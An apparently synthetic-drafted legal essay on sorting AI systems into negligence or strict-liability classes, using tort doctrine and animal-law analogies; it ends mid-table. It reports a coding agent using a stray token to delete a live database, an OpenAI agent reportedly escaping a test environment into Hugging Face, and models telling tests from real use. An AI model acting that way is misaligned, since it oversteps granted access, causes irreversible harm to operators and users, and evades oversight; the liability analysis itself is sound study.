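# Sorting AI Systems into Ordinary and Abnormally Dangerous Categories by Observable Properties

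## Negligence, strict liability and what changes between them

Tort law is the part of private law that decides when a person who has harmed someone else must pay for it. For most accidents, courts in the United States and England apply negligence, under which whoever caused the harm pays only if they failed to take reasonable care. For a short list of activities, such as blasting or keeping wild animals, US courts apply strict liability, under which they must pay even if they took reasonable care. According to Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, ordinary negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers in the US, although many legal scholars have argued for something stricter. To apply strict liability to only some AI systems, courts or legislatures would need to tell them apart by features they can observe.

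### One deleted database

In late April 2026, an AI coding agent was working in a test copy of the systems at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, when it hit a credential problem. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the agent set about fixing the problem unprompted. It found a token for PocketOS's cloud storage in an unrelated file and used it to erase a whole volume, which held the live database, with the backups close by. The deletion took nine seconds, according to *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026).

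Three companies had a part in this. A model is a mathematical function that turns inputs into outputs. This one was Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic, which trained it, is its developer. Cursor, a coding tool from a different company, wraps the model in software that lets it read files and run commands. Model and software together make a system, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "agents" for systems that can act in the world with limited human oversight. A deployer builds a model into a service or puts it to use, which describes both Cursor's maker and PocketOS. (Mallett has Anthropic operating Cursor. That is a mistake, and in a lawsuit it would matter: Anthropic would have to answer for how it trained and tested the model, Cursor's maker for what the tool let the model do, and PocketOS for leaving a powerful token where the agent could find it.)

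This goes beyond the reported facts, but if one of the rental businesses lost its bookings and sued, its claim against PocketOS would start from their contract. The business has no contract with Anthropic, so its claim against Anthropic would have to rely on tort.

### What the victim has to prove

A negligence claim requires duty, breach, causation and damage. Under English law, the loss must also have been foreseeable, according to A&O Shearman's *AI liability no regulation no caselaw no problem for English law*.

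Duty is often easy to establish, because everyone owes a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024, *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*). But courts recognise a duty to prevent financial loss without injury or property damage only in narrow circumstances. Ramakrishnan gives the example of an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer because its developer was careless. Under current doctrine, the developer owes that customer no duty of care. The rental business could lose its case for the same reason, unless the court treats wiped data as damaged property. Strict liability might not help it either, because the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of US common law by the American Law Institute, reserves strict liability for activities with a high risk of *physical* harm (quoted in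 Shavell, 2018, *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*). This comparison assumes that the court accepts the data as property.

Breach is where most of the argument happens, and the best-known way of thinking about it comes from a sunken barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C* broke loose in New York harbour, struck a tanker's propeller and began to leak. Two tugs with pumps could have kept her afloat, but the man who was supposed to be aboard had left the day before, so nobody noticed the leak. Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, reasoned that an owner's duty depends on the probability of an accident (P), the gravity of the injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

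B < P × L

or, in the version economists now use, if the precaution costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. By that reasoning the barge's owner should have had someone aboard during working hours, and it had to bear a third of the damage from the sinking.

Suppose a firm runs a coding agent that can reach other people's records. Without precautions, there is a 2% chance each year that the agent wipes records worth $400,000, an expected harm of $8,000. Having a person approve every deletion would cost $1,500 a year in staff time and cut the chance to 0.5%, reducing the expected harm to $2,000. The firm is negligent if it doesn't take this precaution, because spending $1,500 would save others $6,000. Keeping a duplicate of the records with another provider would cost a further $3,000 a year but save only another $1,000, so reasonable care does not require it. A firm that adopts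 only the approval step has therefore met its legal duty. The remaining $2,000 of expected harm a year is the residual risk, which the victims bear under negligence.

Causation is hard to prove because the victim must connect the injury to the breach, not just to the defendant. If Anthropic should have tested how the model behaves when it comes across stray credentials, and did not, the rental business would need to show that a test would have changed the outcome, perhaps because Anthropic would have added a safeguard. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues that this link will be very difficult to prove because AI models are opaque. Ramakrishnan replies that courts have faced this problem before and loosened the rules. When a manufacturer fails to warn of a danger, for instance, courts often let a jury presume that the victim would have heeded the warning. That seems right as history, but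 each plaintiff would still depend on a particular judge being lenient.

Foreseeability may be the smaller obstacle. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of legal experts led by the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, thinks it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm an AI system causes while acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Its statement, quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, does not bind any court. But after April 2026, it would be hard to call a coding agent's deletion of a database unforeseeable.

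### What strict liability removes and what it leaves

Under strict liability, the victim does not have to prove breach, so the court need not estimate B or P or decide what a careful developer would have tested. Causation is also easier to prove, because the victim only has to show that the agent deleted the data, not that anyone's carelessness led it to do so.

In July 2026 an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face without direct human instruction. Penningtons' *AI liability enters the real world* treats the incident as a liability question. A public interest law nonprofit has since sued OpenAI, and Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports the allegation that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control and lacked proper safeguards. Whatever the legal basis of that suit, a negligence plaintiff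 has to get evidence of what a company knew and which safeguards it had from the company's own files, while a strict liability plaintiff could do without that evidence.

Under strict liability, the victim must still show that this defendant's system did the damage, which can be easy when a company keeps logs and very hard when it doesn't. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that someone whose bank login is stolen may never learn that AI was involved. If a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts, which anyone can then copy and run), there may be no usage records to connect an attack with that model.

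The harm must also be of the kind that makes the activity dangerous. A blasting company is strictly liable for what its explosions break, but negligence governs if its van hits a cyclist on the way to the site. Ramakrishnan describes a version of this limit for AI, in which strict liability would cover only harm that results from a model's abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens, and not harm from capabilities such as sending e-mails efficiently. If a legislature put a model under strict liability because of what it can do in biology, negligence would still govern the rental business's claim over its database.

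Some defences also survive under strict liability. Shavell assumes throughout that a strictly liable party can point to the victim's own carelessness. The Taskforce says that in English law this defence can reduce damages but never eliminate them. Its examples include a user who ignores a system's warnings or doesn't step in when errors first appear. If PocketOS sued on its own behalf, it would have to explain the stray token, which could count as carelessness.

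The practical difference between negligence and strict liability also depends on how courts apply negligence. Ramakrishnan wants courts to let a jury infer carelessness from the bare fact that a model clearly malfunctioned, and mentions a stronger version in which the developer would have to prove that it had been careful. Under the stronger version, victims would get much of the evidentiary help that strict liability offers without anyone having to sort AI systems into classes. But victims would not be compensated when the developer had been careful.

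### How much of the activity takes place

The other main argument for strict liability concerns how often people do dangerous things, rather than how carefully they do them. It comes from the economist Steven Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), which considers drivers who always take due care but still have some accidents. Under negligence, these drivers don't pay for the harm, so they ignore it when deciding whether to make a trip, and they drive too much. Strict liability makes them pay for the harm, so they take it into account.

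His 2018 article gives a numerical example. Taking proper care on a trip costs the driver $50, and the trip still causes $70 of expected harm to other people, so its full cost is $120. The trip is worth $80 to the driver. Under negligence, the driver pays only the $50 and takes the trip for a gain of $30, which leaves society $40 worse off. Under strict liability, the driver would have to pay the full $120 and so stays home.

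The same reasoning applies to the coding agent. Care costs $1,500 a year and residual harm is $2,000, for a full cost of $3,500. If giving the agent access to live records is worth $2,500 to the firm, the firm will do so under a negligence rule but not under strict liability. Strict liability would not make the firm buy the $3,000 duplicate, though, because paying for an extra $1,000 of expected harm is cheaper. When companies sell to the public, strict liability reduces activity by raising prices. In the 1980 article, strictly liable taxi drivers raise their fares to cover expected accidents, and people take fewer taxis. A strictly liable developer would presumably charge more for the use of its model, and customers would use it less.

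Strict liability should also improve precautions that courts can't see. A construction firm might replace an old crane if it pays for every crane accident, but keep using it if it pays only when a victim can prove that a newer one was clearly necessary. Many precautions in AI development seem similarly hard for courts to judge, such as how thoroughly a test team looked for problems and which odd results it followed up.

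All of this matters only where residual risk is large. If the approval step had cut expected harm to $20 a year, shifting that $20 to the firm would make little difference. Shavell sees this as a rough economic justification for one part of the courts' test for abnormally dangerous activities, the part concerning how much danger remains after reasonable care.

In Shavell's own model, strict liability gives victims who know they will be compensated less reason to limit their exposure, so pedestrians walk too much. He proves that no rule based only on care and harm leads both injurers and victims to choose the right level of activity. In 2018 he still judged that controlling injurers' activity usually matters more, partly because people try to avoid serious injury regardless of the liability rule. That reason is weaker when the harm is lost data rather than physical injury.

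Ramakrishnan raises a different objection, arguing that negligence does consider whether to act at all. Courts have held that a drug company breaches its duty by marketing a drug too harmful for anyone to take, and a jury could similarly find that a developer breached its duty by releasing a model. The argument is a good one for the single decision to release a model, but it is less convincing for how much the model is used, since it's hard to imagine a jury asking whether the ten-millionth session was worth its share of the risk.

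The most serious objection is that the firm doesn't capture all the benefits. If the agent's work is also worth $1,500 to outsiders who pay nothing for it, total benefits are $4,000 and costs are $3,500, so strict liability has blocked something worth doing. Shavell's remedy is a subsidy. Ramakrishnan doubts that any legislature could target one precisely enough, because a developer with a generous general subsidy would still want to disable each capability that might get it sued.

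### Defective products and duties before harm

Products liability is, confusingly, also called "strict". It depends on whether a product was defective, and van der Merwe and colleagues describe it as a mixture of standards, some of them close to negligence. Strict liability for an abnormally dangerous activity does not require a defect. Dynamite that explodes when it is meant to is not defective, and neither is a model that finds security flaws when asked. Products liability is also narrower. No state court has clearly settled whether software is a product, and even if AI models are products, Ramakrishnan expects it not to cover harm from models that a company runs only internally, from stolen models and from many models released for free.

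Liability arises after harm, but regulatory duties apply beforehand. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability, to disclose their safety protocols and report incidents. A developer can break these laws without hurting anyone, and can still cause harm while obeying them. Courts treat the breach of a safety rule as strong evidence of negligence, but compliance usually isn't a complete defence. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) argues that whether liability or regulation works better depends on who knows more about the risk, whether injurers could pay for the harm, whether victims would actually sue, and what each system costs to run.

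### The five parts of a sorting rule

Shavell (2018) writes that courts can choose a liability rule based on the "observable characteristics of cases", so society does not need one rule for everything. A rule for making that choice in AI cases would have to settle five things.

Sorting AI systems by danger requires a property that is both related to danger and measurable, but the properties most closely related to danger tend to be harder to measure. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, is easy to state as a number. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. But compute is only a proxy for danger. A capability evaluation, which tests what a model can do, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, measures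 danger more directly but less reliably. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that results from tests before release do not reliably predict real-world risk, and that models now more often distinguish a test from real use.

The rule then needs a line between ordinary and abnormally dangerous systems. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that can carry out a long cyberattack on critical infrastructure by itself, and asks how a court should treat one that merely finds weaknesses in sophisticated code, or only in simple code. He sees no natural boundary between them, only degrees of risk, and concludes that drawing one would require the same judgements that courts already make case by case under negligence. He may be right, but a somewhat arbitrary line can still be useful if developers can tell beforehand which side of it they are on.

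Strict liability also requires deciding who pays. There were three candidates in the PocketOS case. Basing the classification on a property of the model points to Anthropic, while basing it on the set-up (what the agent could reach and who had to approve its actions) points to the other two.

Someone must be able to change the threshold between ordinary and abnormally dangerous systems. In April 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said that other companies would soon have models as capable as Anthropic's newest, which had powerful hacking abilities, and that open-source models from China would follow within a year and a half. A threshold set at that level of ability in spring 2026 would have covered very few models. If Clark is right, by the end of 2027 it would cover models that anyone can download.

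## How animal law separates dangerous kinds from dangerous individuals

Under the common law, the owner of a tiger that mauls a visitor must pay, however strong the cage was. The owner of a Labrador that bites someone pays only if they were careless or already knew that this particular dog was likely to bite. Strict liability can therefore rest on either the kind of animal or the known danger of the individual, and writers on AI have borrowed both ideas.

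The usual justification is that some animals pose an unusual risk. Lior (2020) explains in *AI Entities as AI Agents* that someone who keeps a bear exposes the neighbours to an abnormal danger, and she connects this with the legal scholar George Fletcher's idea of risks that run in only one direction. Neighbours who all keep dogs, by contrast, impose roughly the same risk on one another.

### Animals that are dangerous by kind

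Section 22 of the Restatement (Third) makes the owner or possessor of a wild animal strictly liable for physical harm the animal causes. A wild animal is one from a category that people have not generally domesticated and that is likely to cause personal injury unless restrained.

The UK Parliament's *Animals Act 1971* sets a similar rule for England and Wales. Under section 6(2), a species is dangerous if it is not commonly domesticated in the British Islands and its adults normally have characteristics that make them likely to cause severe damage unless restrained, or that make any damage they cause likely to be severe. The second alternative covers placid animals that weigh several tonnes.

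If an animal belongs to a dangerous kind, its individual temperament makes no difference. In *Behrens v Bertram Mills Circus* (1957), a small dog ran out barking at Bullu, a trained Burmese elephant on her way to the ring at a London circus. Bullu went after the dog and knocked down a booth, injuring Mrs Behrens, who was inside. The judge, Patrick Devlin, thought Bullu no more dangerous than a cow, but he held the circus strictly liable because she was an elephant. He remarked that if an escaped tiger climbed onto someone's bed and gave them a heart attack, it would not matter that "the intentions of the tiger were quite amiable". The Ohio Court of Appeals (1997) similarly held that captive cougars that had grown used to people were still wild, though it was applying a rabies rule and not deciding who should pay for an injury.

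According to Putney's *Injuries By Wild Animals*, courts conclusively presume that the keeper of a wild animal knows what the species is like, so ignorance is no defense. California courts have called the owner of a wild animal "an insurer" against its acts, and Justia's *CACI No. 461. Strict Liability for Injury Caused by Wild Animal* reproduces the passage for use in instructing juries.

This makes the rule easy to apply, because a court needs to know only the animal's species. The harder task is deciding which species are dangerous, and the answer can change, as it did for camels. In *McQuaker v Goddard* (1940), a zoo camel bit a man who was feeding it an apple. The Court of Appeal heard evidence that camels were beasts of burden wherever they lived, with no truly wild population left, and classed them as domestic, so the man could not rely on strict liability. The 1971 Act then replaced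 the old test with domestication *in the British Islands*, where few people keep camels. In 1980 a court held that the camel was a dangerous species, though camels themselves had not changed. Domestication is a proxy for danger, but it also reflects how familiar and useful an animal is in a given place, much as common usage does when courts classify dangerous activities.

The two countries also differ on which harms count. Suppose someone trips over a tiger asleep on a dark path. Under the Act, the keeper is liable for "any damage" the animal causes, so the fall seems to count. Under the older US formulation in Illinois Courts' *Animals* (2003), the injury must come from a dangerous propensity that is characteristic of the species or that the keeper has reason to know of. The fall would probably not count under that test, because sleeping on a path is hardly a dangerous propensity.

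Britain has a separate list for regulation, in a schedule to the Dangerous Wild Animals Act 1976. Anyone who wants to keep a listed kind of animal needs a licence from the local authority and must carry liability insurance. A minister can amend the list. A list of AI models would need amending far more often.

### Individuals with a known dangerous tendency

Under Section 23 of the Restatement (Third), the owner or possessor of an animal outside the dangerous kinds is strictly liable only if he or she "knows or has reason to know" that the animal has dangerous tendencies abnormal for its category, and only for harm that results from those tendencies. Lawyers call this the "one free bite" rule. The name is a little misleading, because a keeper can have reason to know that a dog is dangerous before it bites anyone, for example if it has lunged at the postman.

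The words "abnormal for its category" mattered in the case of Jay Rhodes, an 82-year-old farmer in Washington State. In the summer of 2012, Rhodes let his friend Rodney MacHugh keep a young ram on his land. MacHugh had chosen it as the friendliest of three bottle-raised rams, and Rhodes used to pet it. One day in August, after ewes had joined the ram in the pasture, it butted Rhodes to the ground while he was tending his sprinklers and kept attacking him for up to half an hour. A neighbour threw cantaloupes at the ram until Rhodes could crawl to the gate. He had a concussion, five broken ribs, and a broken sternum and shoulder.

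Rhodes refused to accuse his friend of negligence. He argued instead that all rams are dangerous, so their owners should be strictly liable without any proof of what they knew about the particular ram. A comment to section 23 gave him some support by suggesting that courts might in future consider "particular genders or breeds" whose danger is unusual for the species. In *Rhodes v. MacHugh* (2015), the Washington Court of Appeals declined to do so. It reasoned that rams are more dangerous than ewes, but that this is normal for rams, and that the temper that makes them dangerous is inseparable from their usefulness for breeding. Owners must take more care with a ram than with a ewe, so an injured person can still sue for negligence. The legislature could also change the rule, as it had done for dog bites.

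A developer could argue, like the sheep farmer, that AI's usefulness can't be separated from its danger, because the skill that lets a model find security flaws for a defender also lets it find them for an attacker. But the court also relied on the familiarity of livestock, which the developer could not claim for AI. According to the older Restatement comments that the court quotes, people have kept stud animals "from time immemorial", and the danger has become an ordinary part of life.

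### Behaviour that is normal only in some circumstances

England's version of the rule, section 2(2) of the 1971 Act, has three conditions. In outline:

(a) the damage is of a kind that the animal was likely to cause unless restrained, or that was likely to be severe if the animal caused it;

(b) that likelihood came from characteristics that the species does not normally show, or normally shows only "at particular times or in particular circumstances"; and

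(c) the keeper knew of those characteristics.

An employee's knowledge counts as the keeper's if the employee had charge of the animal. That would matter for a company whose testers had seen a problem that its directors had not.

Condition (b) has caused persistent trouble. On 29 August 1996, a horse ran into Hossein Mirvahedy's car on a dual carriageway, and he was badly hurt. Something unknown had terrified three horses in a field, and they had broken through an electric fence and a wooden one. Litigation Letter's *Liability for panicking horses* reports that the fencing was adequate and the owners had not been careless. Mirvahedy could therefore recover damages only under strict liability.

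A horse that is frightened enough will normally bolt, and courts could read condition (b) in two ways in such a case. *Bodey v Hall*, a later decision, names the two readings after earlier cases. On the *Breedon* reading, a horse that does what any horse would do in the circumstances is behaving normally, so there is no strict liability. On the *Cummings* reading, the second half of the condition covers behaviour that horses show only in particular circumstances, including panic. In *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003), the House of Lords adopted the *Cummings* reading by three votes to two, and the owners had to pay.

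The odd result is that an animal's keeper can escape strict liability because the animal is *always* dangerous in the relevant way. In *Mirvahedy v Henley and another*, Lord Nicholls, who was in the majority, discussed a cow that might do serious damage simply because it is heavy. Cows are always heavy, so the danger may fall outside condition (b), while a horse that is dangerous only now and then falls inside it.

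Parliament could have avoided this by enacting the Law Commission's 1967 draft, which the Court of Appeal set out in *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2001). The draft required only that the animal's own characteristics made damage likely, or likely to be severe, and that the keeper knew of them or the law treated them as known. It did not compare the animal with the rest of its species, so the cow and the horse would have been treated alike.

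Later courts have also stretched the knowledge condition. According to Thompsons Solicitors' *Horse rider's incompetence is part of strict liability terms under Animals Act*, the Court of Appeal has held that it is enough for a keeper to know that horses in general tend to behave a certain way in the circumstances, even if the keeper doesn't know that this horse has ever done so. The test for dangerous individuals is now nearly the same as the test for dangerous kinds, because an owner can be strictly liable for behavior that is common among horses even if their own horse has never shown it before.

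The injured person must still prove what happened. In a case described in Civil Litigation Brief's *Proving Things 256* (2025), a rider fell when a horse swerved on a training gallop. The judge found only that the horse "saw or heard something, or thought it saw or heard something", and the rider lost. The same judge noted fifty years of criticism of section 2. Mulheron's *Liability for Animals* lists several attempts to rewrite the section, including bills in 2007 and 2008 and a government consultation in 2009, but its three conditions remain in force.

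### When breed becomes the test

Breed is a category between species and individual. In *Tracey v. Solesky* (2012), Maryland's highest court tried using breed to identify dangerous dogs, but the resulting rule lasted two years.

In 2007 a pit bull escaped from its pen in Towson and attacked Dominic Solesky, aged ten, who nearly died. His family sued the dog owners' landlord, Dorothy Tracey. The trial judge threw out the claim for lack of evidence that she had known the dog was dangerous. In April 2012 the Court of Appeals voted four to three to change the common law. A victim would have to show only that the dog was a pit bull or a pit bull cross, and that the owner, or a landlord with the power to forbid the dog, knew or had reason to know that it was. The victim would no longer have to show that the particular dog was known to be vicious.

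The rule's coverage of cross-breeds soon caused trouble, because nobody had said how much pit bull ancestry a dog needed or how a landlord was supposed to recognise it. In August 2012 the court removed cross-breeds from the rule, leaving only purebred pit bulls. The rule was still unclear, because "pit bull" is a loose name for several breeds and many of the dogs people call pit bulls have no pedigree. Landlords reacted despite this uncertainty, including Armistead Gardens, a large housing cooperative in Baltimore, which told residents to get rid of their pit bulls and was sued by one of the residents.

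Maryland's legislature abolished the breed rule in April 2014. It changed the burden of proof after an injury instead of trying to identify dangerous dogs in advance. Under the statute, proof that a dog of any breed injured someone creates a presumption that its owner knew or should have known it was dangerous, which the owner can try to rebut. If the dog was running loose, the owner is liable regardless of what they knew, with some exceptions. For landlords, the statute restored the law as it stood before the decision, without regard to breed.

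Britain, by contrast, has made its definition more precise, though for a criminal ban and not for liability. After a series of fatal attacks, the government added the American XL Bully to the types restricted under the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991. Since February 2024 it has been an offence in England and Wales to own one without a certificate of exemption. The official definition, published in October 2023, sets a minimum shoulder height of 51 cm for adult males and 48 cm for adult females. A dog of that height counts if it also has a substantial number of listed features, such as a heavy, broad head and a muscular body, regardless of its parentage or what the seller called it.

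Height is useful in a sorting rule because two people with a tape measure will get nearly the same answer. It is useless alone, since it would also catch greyhounds and Great Danes. The definition therefore also relies on an inspector's judgement of heads and muscles, and its phrase "a substantial number" sets no exact threshold. An owner with a borderline dog may not know whether it is legal. Owners later registered more than 50,000 dogs for exemption, some presumably as a precaution.

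### How well breed can be seen, and what it predicts

Olson and colleagues (2015) tested how reliably people recognise pit bulls. At each of four Florida animal shelters, four staff members recorded the likely breed of the same 30 dogs, for a total of 16 assessors and 120 dogs. A commercial laboratory then tested the dogs' DNA from blood samples. The tests identified 25 dogs (21%) as pit bull types, while at least one assessor had given that label to 62 (52%). Individual assessors recognised between 33% and 75% of the true pit bull types and correctly ruled out between 52% and 100% of the other dogs.

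Those figures are worse for a liability rule than they may look, because more than half of the dogs an assessor labels as pit bulls could be something else. An assessor from the middle of the range recognises 60% of pit bulls and correctly clears 80% of other dogs. Among 100 dogs, of which 21 are pit bulls, that assessor would correctly label about 13 as pit bulls (0.6 × 21) and wrongly label about 16 (0.2 × 79). Shelter dogs are a hard test because many are mixtures, but Maryland's court also included mixtures at first and then had to drop them.

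Even a perfect label would say little about behaviour. Morrill and colleagues (2022) collected owners' answers about the behaviour of 18,385 dogs and sequenced the DNA of 2,155 of them. Breed explained about 9% of the variation in behaviour between individual dogs. If breed explains a share R² of the variation, the typical error of a prediction that uses breed, compared with one that ignores it, is

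√(1 − R²) = √0.91 ≈ 0.95

so knowing the breed makes the typical error about 5% smaller. It helped more with how readily dogs follow commands. For how easily a dog is provoked, the trait closest to what a liability rule cares about, breed was almost uninformative.

This doesn't rule out breed as a proxy for *severity*. The study relied on owners' reports of temperament, and the owners of a terrier and a mastiff may give identical answers about two dogs that would do very different damage. The 1971 Act treats the likelihood of damage and its likely severity as alternatives, and the XL Bully definition, with its emphasis on size and build, makes more sense as a measure of severity.

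The evidence on whether breed laws reduce bites is mixed. Raghavan and colleagues (2013) studied hospital admissions for dog bites in the Canadian province of Manitoba, where 16 municipalities had banned pit bulls at different times. Across the province, admissions fell from 3.47 to 2.84 per 100,000 people a year. The rate in Winnipeg, which had a ban, fell from 1.29 to 1.10 times the rate in Brandon, which had none. Among people under 20, the ratio fell from 1.28 to 0.92. These results suggest that the bans helped, but the comparison with Brandon could easily mislead because the city had only about 40,000 people and, at the provincial rate, would see just one or two admissions a year.

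Nilson and colleagues (2018) used emergency department records from Odense, Denmark, to examine a 2010 law that banned 13 breeds and required muzzles and leads for the dogs that remained. They modelled the trend in bites before and after the law and found little or no effect on the total. Emergency visits include many minor bites and hospital admissions do not, so both findings could be right. Removing a few powerful breeds might prevent some terrible injuries without changing the number of bites much. Both studies concern bans, whereas a liability rule leaves the dog legal but makes it more expensive to keep. Maryland's liability rule did not last long enough to provide much evidence about its effects.

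### Carrying the categories over to AI

In *Digital Analogues (Intro)*, an essay for general readers, the lawyer Matthew Scherer (2016) imagines a farmer whose pet, Fang, kills a neighbour's chickens. If Fang is a wolf, the farmer must pay even if Fang had always been tame, but the owner of a Chihuahua may owe nothing without evidence of earlier violence. Scherer suggests that the law could perhaps treat autonomous weapons like wild animals, and systems that seem innocuous or have a proven safety record like domestic ones.

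Letting a safety record move an AI system from strict liability to negligence would depart from animal law. As *Behrens* shows, a good record does not make an elephant a domestic animal, and it would not change the classification of the wolf in Scherer's own example. Such a rule would give developers a reason to build up a safety record, which may be desirable.

Scherer's longer article, *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018), treats animals as only one of several analogies, alongside products, children and employees. Pearson reports in *Whodunit?* that Scherer called strict liability "too blunt an instrument" for systems that learn, and preferred a combination of rules from agency law, which governs when one person is legally responsible for what another does on their behalf.

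Lior rejects the animal analogy outright. She argues first that distinguishing the two categories adds nothing, because both lead to strict liability. This understates the importance of knowledge, the issue on which Rhodes lost. She also argues that sorting AI systems into wild and domestic would be arbitrary, because they are opaque and because all of them, having been trained for a purpose, are domesticated in a technical sense. The opacity argument seems the weaker of these. Courts could classify elephants as dangerous without understanding why they charge, because there was a very long record of how elephants behave. No comparable record exists for a newly released model.

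It is also hard to decide who counts as the keeper. In *The First Byte Rule*, as Pearson describes it, the law student Hilyard Nichols chooses the developer and proposes allowing one harmful incident before strict liability begins. Pearson objects that a developer does not control a model in a customer's hands the way an owner controls a dog, and that AI harms are harder to classify than bites, so one incident may not put anyone on notice of the next. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) would instead choose the user, under a new statute based on the 1971 Act. A "dangerous species" might then include an agent with known criminal features or one without safeguards. Unlike the Act, however, the proposal makes liability depend on the user's knowledge even for dangerous species, so it loses the main advantage of the first route. The paper also concedes that users would rarely have that knowledge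 if misbehaviour is random and sporadic.

Under section 6(3) of the 1971 Act, a keeper is anyone who owns the animal or has it in their possession, so there can be several. In the deletion of PocketOS's database, the keepers could include Anthropic, as owner of the model, and perhaps Cursor's maker or PocketOS, as possessor of the agent. Under the Act, a person who gives up an animal remains its keeper until somebody else becomes one. By analogy, a developer that published a model's weights would stop being the keeper of each copy as soon as someone downloaded it. Responsibility would pass to the downloader, who may be anonymous and unable to pay.

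Pearson thinks neither the domestic nor the wild category suits AI. He points out that dogs and cats have lived with people for thousands of years, while chatbots have been widely available for about three, and their makers design them to look friendly and simple. He rejects the wild category because a model is not going to break out of a computer and attack the neighbour's toddler, "at least, not yet". His claim that a model won't break out looks weaker since the OpenAI agent reportedly broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

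Pearson proposes protecting users from liability for mere negligence, with exceptions for users with technical expertise, users who have already seen the same model commit a similar wrong, and anyone who deliberately uses a model obviously designed to be dangerous. The second exception is the known-tendency rule, as Pearson acknowledges, and the third looks much like the rule for wild animals. Although he argues against the two categories, his exceptions largely reproduce them, which suggests they are hard to avoid.

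### A kind that does not breed true

The main problem with the analogy is that AI models have no species. One elephant's behaviour is evidence about another's because elephants inherit their traits and the species changes very slowly, so a court in 1957 could rely on a classification from 1890. Developers replace their models within months, and a new version may lack an old fault or have a new one. Other people also modify models by training them further or giving them different tools.

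One individual's behaviour is better evidence about its kind when the individuals are identical copies of an AI model than when they are animals. If one copy deletes a database when it runs into a credential problem, every other copy in the same set-up has much the same disposition, whereas one vicious spaniel proves little about spaniels. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* raises the question of whether the tendency belongs to the copy or to the model when it considers punishing AI agents. A penalty on a single instance achieves nothing, because the user can open a new chat, while a penalty on the model also affects every instance that has done nothing wrong. The paper quotes *How to Count AIs* (2026), in which Arbel, Salib and Goldstein write that agents "can copy, split, merge, swarm, and vanish at will".

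The same uncertainty would affect the known-tendency rule. A dog that has bitten someone is still the same dog after obedience classes, and its owner still knows about the bite. But a developer that retrains a model after an incident and gives it a new version number could argue that the new version is a different individual with no known dangerous tendency. A court could treat successive versions as one individual, but it would still have to decide when a version had changed enough to count as a new one, and Maryland's experience with cross-breeds suggests that this could be difficult.

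Under the Restatement, a tendency must also be unusual for the animal's category. If every capable coding agent occasionally uses credentials it was not meant to have, the habit is normal for coding agents, as butting is for rams, and the developer would escape strict liability. On the House of Lords' reading of the 1971 Act, a normal habit could still qualify if it appears only in particular circumstances. The result also depends on how widely the category is drawn, whether as coding agents, all language models or all software. The Act defines "species" to include sub-species and variety, so a spaniel can be compared with other spaniels, but there is no agreed taxonomy of AI models.

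Some scholars have looked to other parts of animal law to avoid the problem. *Putting the Reins on Autonomous Vehicle Liability* compares self-driving cars to horses because both perceive their surroundings and can act dangerously after misreading them. Keating, in *Pouring New Wine into Old Skins*, suggests strict liability for self-driving cars on the model of animal trespass, which requires neither a dangerous species nor a known tendency. Under section 4 of the 1971 Act, the owner of cattle that stray onto another person's land and damage it is liable even if the cattle are docile. Under section 3, the keeper of a dog that kills livestock is liable regardless of breed. Maryland's provision for dogs running loose works in much the same way.

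These rules sort cases by what happened. An AI version might make a company strictly liable whenever its agent enters another firm's systems without permission. A court would not have to decide whether the agent was abnormally dangerous, but the rule would apply equally to a small firm's error-prone assistant and the most capable model.

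## How courts and statutes decide that an activity is abnormally dangerous

Strict liability for dangerous activities, as opposed to dangerous animals, began with the English case *Rylands v Fletcher*. In the 1860s John Rylands had a reservoir built to supply his mill. The water broke through an abandoned shaft and ruined Thomas Fletcher's neighbouring coal mines. Rylands himself had not been careless, but the courts made him pay. The judge Colin Blackburn reasoned that anyone who collects on their land something "likely to do mischief if it escapes" keeps it there at their own peril. When the House of Lords upheld the decision in 1868, Lord Cairns added that the use of the land had to be "non-natural" for the rule to apply.

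That phrase needed much interpretation. In *Rickards v Lothian* (1913), which Shavell summarises, an intruder made a fourth-floor washroom overflow, and the water damaged books in a storeroom two floors below. The building's manager was not strictly liable, because ordinary plumbing creates no great risk. Water did the damage in both cases, so the different outcomes depended on how much water the defendant had collected and for what purpose.

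American courts reached a similar rule through blasting cases. In June 1895, contractors near Irvington, New York, set off dynamite under an elm tree, and a piece of the stump flew 412 feet and killed Annie Harten, aged 19, on a public road. In *Sullivan v. Dunham* (1900), included in Open Casebook's *Strict Liability*, the New York Court of Appeals held that her family did not have to prove negligence. The same court did require proof of negligence if a blast cracked a house by shaking the ground or the air. This distinction was easy to apply because anyone can see whether a rock has landed in a garden. But it had little to do with danger, since a shock wave can wreck a house as thoroughly as a rock can, and New York abandoned it in 1969.

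### From two conditions to six factors and back

The American Law Institute generalized the case law in its first Restatement, in 1938. An activity was "ultrahazardous" if it necessarily involved a risk of serious harm that the utmost care could not eliminate, and if it was not a matter of common usage. In 1977 the second Restatement changed the name to "abnormally dangerous" and replaced the two conditions with six factors in section 520. A court can observe part of each factor but has to judge the rest.

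| Factor | What a court can observe | What it has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| (a) A high degree of risk of some harm | Accident rates, if the activity is old enough to have them | Which activity the rate should describe, and how high is high |
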